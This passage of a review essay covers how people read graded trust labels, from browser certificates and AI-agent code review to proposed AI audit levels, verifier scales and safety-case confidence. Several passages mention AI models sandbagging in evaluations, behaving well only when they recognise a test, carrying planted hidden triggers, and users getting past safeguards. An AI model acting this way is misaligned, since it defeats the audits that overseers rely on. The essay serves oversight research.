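People can also ignore a top grade. Websites use certificates to prove to a browser that it has reached the right address and to set up an encrypted connection. To get an ordinary certificate, a site's owner only has to show control of the address. An extended-validation certificate costs more, and the issuer also checks the legal identity of the company behind the site. Browsers used to display that company's name beside the address, often in green. Customers were supposed to notice if the name was missing from what looked like their bank's website.

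Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether people relied on the company name shown in Google's Chrome browser. They removed the name for some users and compared their behaviour with that of users who still saw it. If people relied on the name, removing it should have made some of them leave the page or hesitate to enter their details. Most measures of behaviour did not change.

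This experiment used genuine sites, but customers who don't react when the name disappears from their real bank's site are unlikely to notice that it is missing from a good copy. People may be more alert on a page that looks odd, but a good fake doesn't look odd. The higher grade therefore cost website owners money and gave their visitors little or no protection.

Paying attention might not have helped much. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. The well-known payments company Stripe was registered in another state. Both certificates were accurate, since each named a real company, but a visitor who saw the name would surely have thought of the payments company. The grade covered legal identity, not whether the company was honest or was the one the visitor had in mind.

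Chrome moved the company name into a menu in September 2019, and Firefox did the same a month later. The padlock, which marked any encrypted connection, lasted longer. People did notice the padlock, but they read too much into it. When Google announced in 2023 that Chrome would replace it with a neutral settings icon, the company reported that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study had correctly understood what the padlock meant. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had a padlock too.

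Chrome now gives encrypted sites no mark of approval and labels unencrypted ones "Not secure". This makes sense when almost every site is encrypted, because a warning that seldom appears is easier to notice than a padlock that is always there. The label doesn't help with phishing sites that encrypt their traffic, and people may still assume that a site without a warning is safe.

### Reviewers who approve more as they go

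On sites such as GitHub, programmers propose changes to a project by submitting pull requests, which somebody reviews before the changes go in. AI agents now submit pull requests too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during about seven months of 2025. The pull requests had no label showing how well anyone had checked the code. The study is relevant here because the reviewers kept approving work from the same sources, like an overseer who sees "proven" from the same tool every week.

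Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest, and the typical time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

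The paper's most prominent figure is larger, a rise of 14.5 percentage points between the earliest and latest tenths of reviews, but it calls for more caution. Yu and colleagues seem to have sorted reviews by how many the reviewer had already done. If so, the latest tenth comes only from people who did a great many reviews, and they may have been more lenient from the start. The comparison of each person's earlier and later reviews avoids that problem.

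Yu and colleagues think that the reviewers mostly became habituated, inspecting less after many good experiences. They note that the median pull request did not get smaller, so the later ones were probably not just simpler. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects also fell over the same months, so the reviewers were evidently not becoming more lenient about everything. The approval rate for human-written pull requests was about 7 percentage points above the rate for the agents' pull requests in January 2025, and about 10 points below it by June.

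But better code could produce the same pattern. All four of the main agents received updates in 2025, and a reviewer who gets better code should approve more of it and will find less to comment on. Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would keep inspecting just as closely, but by the review threshold, a careful reviewer should check less when the chance of a fault falls. The size of a pull request is also a poor measure of its quality. Human-written pull requests may even have become harder to approve, if developers had started giving the more routine work to agents.

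Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from the effect of the date, and found that experience predicted approval better. This is some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation. But the two effects are hard to separate because each person gains experience over time.

A growing backlog may also explain some of the change. The longer delays probably mean that pull requests waited longer for review, not that reviewers spent more time reading them, and a reviewer with a long queue may approve a routine change quickly. A backlog is still a problem for oversight, but the remedy is fewer reviews or more reviewers, whereas habituation would require restoring reviewers' attention.

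Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so their study shows that reviewers changed, but not that they changed for the worse. The reviewers had become too trusting if their later approvals let through more serious bugs per pull request, but had saved time sensibly if bugs stayed rare. Coding agents have also improved a great deal since 2025. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, having a second person inspect long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates alongside later defects. Tracking later defects would do most to settle whether reviewers are too trusting, especially if somebody also checked a random sample of the approved changes.

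### Training, tasks and outcomes

| Setting | Who received the grade | What followed from it | Comparison with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Radiologists | One reading or two | Cancers at screening and up to two years later |
| Mortgage bonds | Mostly professional investors | Lower capital requirements for high grades, but no set amount of checking | Downgrades and losses, mostly after the crash |
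| Browser certificates | Anyone using the web | Nothing | An experiment on behaviour, not on fraud |
| Code review | Programmers, who had no grade | A review of each pull request | None in the study |

Expertise alone does not explain the differences. Bond investors were professionals with a lot to lose, and they still priced American AAA bonds less carefully than lower-rated ones. Web users had no training, but training may not have made a company name worth checking on every visit.

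Linking grades to a task seems more promising. The trial's designers decided in advance how much checking went with each score, with a minimum of one reading, so radiologists did not have to decide how much checking to do for a score of 4. The minimum limited both the harm from over-trust and the work saved, since even perfectly accurate scores could not have removed much more than half the readings. The bond rules, in contrast, attached a financial reward to the top grade without requiring the holder to look at the loans. However, people can put less and less effort into a fixed task, as the code reviewers may have done even though every pull request in the study got a review.

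Breast screening's other advantage was timely outcomes. The researchers could use the registry to look for missed cancers among women with every score, including the lowest, so they didn't need random checks to find out whether the favourable grades were safe. With mortgage bonds, years of rising house prices kept defaults low among good and bad loans alike, because borrowers in difficulty could usually sell the house or refinance. An investor who checked the record of AAA bonds in 2006 would have found it excellent, but almost any rating method would have looked good over that period.

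## Tiered verdicts proposed for AI systems

Designers have proposed graded AI labels for whole companies, single systems and individual claims, but hardly anyone has tested the labels on the people who would read them. Researchers can count the cancers missed at each breast-screening score, but no comparable record exists yet for AI labels.

### Grading the audit

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. An outside auditor examines information that the public can't see. At higher levels, the auditor checks more directly and relies less on the company's word.

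| Level | Time and access | Scope | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off | One system and the decisions about it | Most of what the company states about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to internals, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across departments | One or more systems, plus the company's wider practices | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
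| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, records of computing use | Everything the company does | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Everything, including attempts to deceive | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks, or an unknown attack on well-studied cryptography |

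At AAL-1, an auditor checking the claim that a model can't help people carry out new kinds of cyberattack might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of this ability. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun some of the company's own tests, look for signs that the model had deliberately underperformed, and confirm that customers get the same model. An AAL-3 auditor would follow training runs as they happened and could notice a large one that the company had not disclosed. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think it might one day be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

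These levels grade the audit, not the system, so a company whose AAL-3 audit found its models badly protected against theft has a higher level than one whose AAL-1 audit found nothing alarming. Readers therefore need both the level and the audit's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. Most published audits at high levels could then reach favorable conclusions, and readers might start to treat the level as a safety score.

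A lead auditor weighs the findings, since the framework has no formula for combining them. The auditor has to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part misleads people about the whole. An auditor might examine the flagship product and miss a riskier internal model, or test settings that the company later changes. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model files behind it poorly protected. An AAL-1 audit rules out few of these errors. The audit report should therefore list what the auditor left out and why, along with the level, the conclusions and the reasoning.

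Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading few aim for AAL-2 soon. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They don't settle which level a given decision calls for. Unlike SILs, the levels have no target error rate, so a buyer can't compare them with a review threshold.

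Findings stop being valid when the facts behind them change. Each certificate should name the model version, safety settings and deployment route it depends on, and define which changes count as material. A material change would downgrade the certificate automatically or flag it for review. Auditors would reassess slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year and after events such as a new release, and would monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

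This rule matters a good deal for short audits. If material changes came at random, once every six weeks on average, a three-week audit of a fixed version would have a 39% chance of being out of date by the day it ended. Deciding what counts as material is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus. They call for measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They report no test of whether a board member or insurer understands what an AAL-2 audit leaves out.

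### Grading the strength of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of dangerous systems to provide mathematical guarantees. Their approach has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks the AI against both. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10:

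| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests: improvised at level 1, standardised at 2, with randomly varied situations at 3 |
| 4–5 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures, using the system's internal states at level 5 |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever, concentrating first on likely trouble spots at level 7 |
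| 8 | The same, plus a calculation of how much is still uncovered when the search stops |
| 9 | A valid upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. They think level 9 suffices for formal proofs because a small program, such as Lean's kernel, can check them.

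The scale rates the verification method, not the safety of the system. A level 9 verifier might validly establish that a system's probability of failure is at most 40%, and the system would still be unacceptable. The reader therefore needs to know that limit as well as the level.

The guarantee also depends on the other two parts. Specifications have their own scale, from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a specification that captures everything people might want in every context). A level 2 specification consists of ordinary-language rules that an opaque AI system interprets. Even a perfect verifier can't make up for a specification that omits the relevant harm, a problem that has occurred in some verified software.

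Errors in the world model accumulate too. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proof covering *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. At *ε* = 0.1%, that minimum is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Even when a proof is valid, its world model can become outdated, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create situations nobody has seen before. They use their scale to compare research approaches and did not test it as a label for overseers.

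### A rating set by the weakest part

For more ordinary systems, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, adapt the language of financial auditing. An outside assessor interviews the people involved, from the executives who wanted the system to those it affects, and collects data, code and test results. The assessor then grades 41 topics, such as data collection, monitoring and the response to harm. Each topic gets one grade for the team's process and one for the outcome: lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The whole system receives one of four ratings:

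1. The assessor had too little access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets baseline expectations, without evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

A system's weakest part determines its rating. One lagging grade limits it to a 2, and one basic grade limits it to a 3. If the rules apply to process and outcome separately, as seems intended, a 4 requires 82 grades of intermediate or better. If an organisation had an independent 99% chance of reaching that standard on each grade, it would earn a 4 about 44% of the time.

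This rule prevents a company from hiding a weakness behind strengths elsewhere, but it ignores severity. Poor record-keeping lowers the rating as much as having no way to switch off a harmful model. The first step also differs from the other three because it describes the assessor's access, not the system. The rules give it priority, so a system with a serious failure at one stage and missing records at another would get a 1. Readers would find the failure only by checking the ratings for each stage, which the report also lists.

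Kim and colleagues tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, interviewing 11 people. The interviews uncovered problems, including that one tool had never gone into use and that its designer described it as something "no one was asking for". But the researchers did not collect outcome evidence such as performance data, so half of the matrix remained untested. If they had applied their rules strictly, both systems would presumably have received a 1.

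Kim and colleagues also presented the method to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Most expected it to be usable, although three worried about errors, for instance if assessors judged the same evidence differently. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment. These experts might carry out or undergo an assessment, so their reactions are useful, but no one had to decide whether to approve a system based on a finished rating. Each report gives the date of the review, but the ratings have no expiry date, although Kim and colleagues would ideally repeat the process after every stage of development.

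### Verdicts on single claims

A verdict on each claim avoids some of these problems, because a reader can see which claim failed. Sun and colleagues use five verdicts for work done by an AI agent:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every required check passed with conclusive evidence, some of it from the delivered work itself |
| Supported | Every check passed, but some evidence was limited |
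| Partial | Every check that ran passed, but one could not run or the work missed an optional requirement |
| Unverified | A check failed to finish, or the only evidence was the record of the agent's actions |
| Refuted | A check found a conclusive violation of a requirement |

Missing evidence never counts as a pass. An intermediate claim takes the lowest verdict among its own checks and the claims it depends on. The final claim is exempt from this rule because a faulty argument can still lead to a correct result. The system instead checks the final claim against requirements that a separate model derives from the task without access to the agent's account. If the agent revises a claim, everything that depends on it becomes stale.

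In two of the six tasks where the system chose badly, it gave the top grade, "verified", to a failing attempt because its checks relied on files the agent had left behind. In two others, it refuted the only successful attempt because it read a requirement too literally.

So far, only machines have read these verdicts. When Sun and colleagues sent refutations back to an agent while it worked, it completed 73 of 87 command-line tasks, compared with 63 without them. The work took about ten times as long. This is good evidence that an agent can use the verdicts, but it doesn't show how a person would treat the word "verified".

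*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing human readers. Its system checks claims in research papers by searching the literature, working through derivations and, where possible, running the code. It labels a claim "supported" if the evidence is sufficient, "flawed" if no reasonable explanation could resolve the problem, and "questioned" if the authors might resolve the doubt or the evidence is evenly balanced. If there is too little evidence, it labels the claim "unverified" and notes what is missing. The report lists flawed claims first and makes no recommendation on the paper as a whole.

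In a comparison on 300 papers, FactReview marked 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims as supported, while the next-best system marked 15.3%. FactReview was also more cautious with well-supported claims, recognising 77.6% of them compared with the other system's 81.7%. An overseer instead needs to know how often a "supported" verdict is wrong, which depends on how many claims are bad. At FactReview's rates, about 2% of supported verdicts would be wrong if one claim in five were bad and the rest well supported, and about 8% if half were bad.

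In a study of 36 papers, reviewers using FactReview found 9.4 issues per paper, compared with 5.6 working alone, and spent 74.1% less time. These gains may have come more from the report's evidence and explanations than from its four labels, because the study compared having the whole report with having none. The averages also don't measure how often reviewers accepted a bad claim because it was marked "supported", and a reviewer could do well on both measures by copying issues from the report.

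R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) has no comparable results. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, presents it as a single-author specification that nobody has validated. It covers a complete system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. Evidence about a claim has a status, a level for the tester's independence, an expiry date, and a list of the components it depends on. Unresolved evidence never counts as safe, and no overall score lets a strength hide a weakness. A named person makes a decision from the evidence under a separate set of rules.

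The list of dependencies makes expiry more precise. If the retailer replaced the language model behind its refund agent, the evidence that the agent looks up orders first would lapse. Evidence that a separate server blocks refunds above $500 could remain valid, unless the server also changed. R-BED credits a safeguard only if a test shows it works under realistic failures. This rule is sensible, given how often people approved overreaching actions in the permission experiments. Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented refund agent and lists seven hypotheses for others to test.

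### How sure to be of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim usually doesn't indicate how much confidence a decision-maker should have in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for the claim that releasing an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper uses Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for assessing the logic of a case before assigning the case a probability.

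Reviewers first look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it challenges is "unsupported", and so is every claim that rests on it, up to the main one. This is another weakest-part rule, and it keeps people from relying on a high probability when the argument behind it is broken.

One claim in the safety case is that, if the AI made a new type of cyberattack possible, the company would detect the attack and take the AI offline within seven days. To do this, the company must detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more and shut down the AI within another day. Each of these three steps has one probability based on its evidence and another that the evidence is reliable. A seventh probability covers the reasoning that joins the three. With illustrative values from 0.6 to 0.9, the product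 of all seven is about 17%. A more conservative method adds up the seven doubts (1 minus each probability) and subtracts the total from 1. The doubts here add up to 1.5, so the lower limit on confidence is zero.

To reach 95% confidence by either method, each of the seven elements would need about 99.3%. In a case with 70 elements, each would need about 99.93%. The product requires the elements to be independent, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit on overall confidence however the doubts are related. Barrett and colleagues, however, describe both methods as assuming independence.

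They found difficulties beyond the arithmetic. Experts have to guess many of the probabilities. The same team and budget may affect detection, revision and shutdown, so the three are unlikely to be independent. A more thorough case may also score worse, because every added claim adds some doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but the corrections are subjective.

Barrett and colleagues suggest having a panel of language models estimate the probabilities, which would make the process easier to repeat, though the estimates could still be wrong. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they think the numbers are more useful for comparing versions of a case than as an absolute measure of confidence.

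For executives, they propose a chart that separately rates the evidence, the argument, expert agreement and numerical confidence. They prefer "a 10% chance of harm" to "a 90% chance of no harm" because the second wording may encourage risk-taking. They call for randomised trials to test whether such charts help people decide, but did not run one.

### Whether tests can show that a danger is absent

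*Position*, the 2026 paper on governments' demands for safety claims that nobody can fully verify, raises a problem for all these scales. Regulators may want to know that a model has no hidden dangerous ability, or that it will not deceive its operators. Behavioural tests can prove a danger exists by producing an example, but if they find none, that shows only that none appeared in the situations tested.

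Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons why this matters for AI. Somebody could plant a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find without knowing it. A model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Attackers may also search harder than testers. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

One reply is to make a weaker claim, for which the evidence can be stronger. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car completes a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The calculation used for SILs gives about 63% confidence in that limit, and 95% confidence in a limit of three per million miles. These limits hold only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.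 Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest replacing "no cyber risk" with a stated limit on the chance of a large loss.

Another reply is to look beyond behaviour. At higher AALs, auditors would examine a model's internal workings, remove its safeguards and check how the company had used its computers. This makes concealment harder, but Brundage and colleagues list things that could go undetected even at AAL-4. A third reply is to monitor the system after release and shut it down if a new danger appears. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure of detecting an attack of an unknown kind, and suggest emphasising resilience more, so that society can withstand undetected failures.

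The objection seems right about absolute claims of absence. Tests can still give useful evidence to a regulator who accepts a limited claim, provided the verdict states the limit and the conditions. Formal proof can support a stronger claim, but only within the world model.

### What readers might do with these verdicts

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias mainly by requiring overseers to be aware of it. Overseers must also be able to interpret a system's output, override it and stop the system. The article sets no limit on how often they may accept wrong output. For some uses of remote biometric identification, it also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

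Awareness may not be enough, since the early radiology trainees had less confidence in misleading risk estimates but still made worse decisions. Applying that result to AI oversight is an inference from one small experiment in medicine. Article 14 also concerns the AI system's output, so it probably doesn't protect a manager who relies too much on an audit level.

Other findings suggest how people might read the proposed verdicts, but each comparison here is also an inference from another field:

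- **From web browsers:** people may take "very high assurance" to mean "very safe", as many took the padlock to mean more than an encrypted connection. Printing the audit's conclusion beside its level might help.
- **From public-health messages:** readers may treat "unverified" as bad news, as they did when told that evidence "could be high or could be low" in quality. That fits R-BED's rule against treating unresolved evidence as safe, but it could lead overseers to reject sound systems that nobody has tested yet.
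- **From intelligence work:** Kim and colleagues' rule may give most systems the same low rating, which would then be as uninformative as the B2 grade on most army reports. Barrett and colleagues' chart has a different problem. Their example combines good ratings for evidence and argument with low numerical confidence, and analysts were least consistent when two grades conflicted.
- **From alarm experiments:** overseers may merge many of the eleven verifier levels if they have only two possible actions. They may also start to ignore automatic downgrades. If only one update in 50 changes the risk but every update triggers a downgrade, 98% of the warnings will be false. R-BED's list of dependencies could reduce that number.
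- **From breast screening:** a grade may work better if it comes with a set task. A firm could require its own tests after an AAL-1 audit, for example, and only a check for recent changes after an AAL-3 audit.
- **From experiments with AI output:** links to evidence may help reviewers more than a confident explanation. FactReview provides such links, but reviewers can benefit from them only if they have time to follow them.
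- **From bail decisions:** an approving manager may follow a respected auditor's conclusion to avoid blame, even while doubting it. A clearer scale would not remove that motive.
- **From bond ratings:** auditors may favour companies that could give them more work, as rating agencies favoured large issuers. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger, and at AAL-3 they would require the payment to come from somebody other than the audited company.
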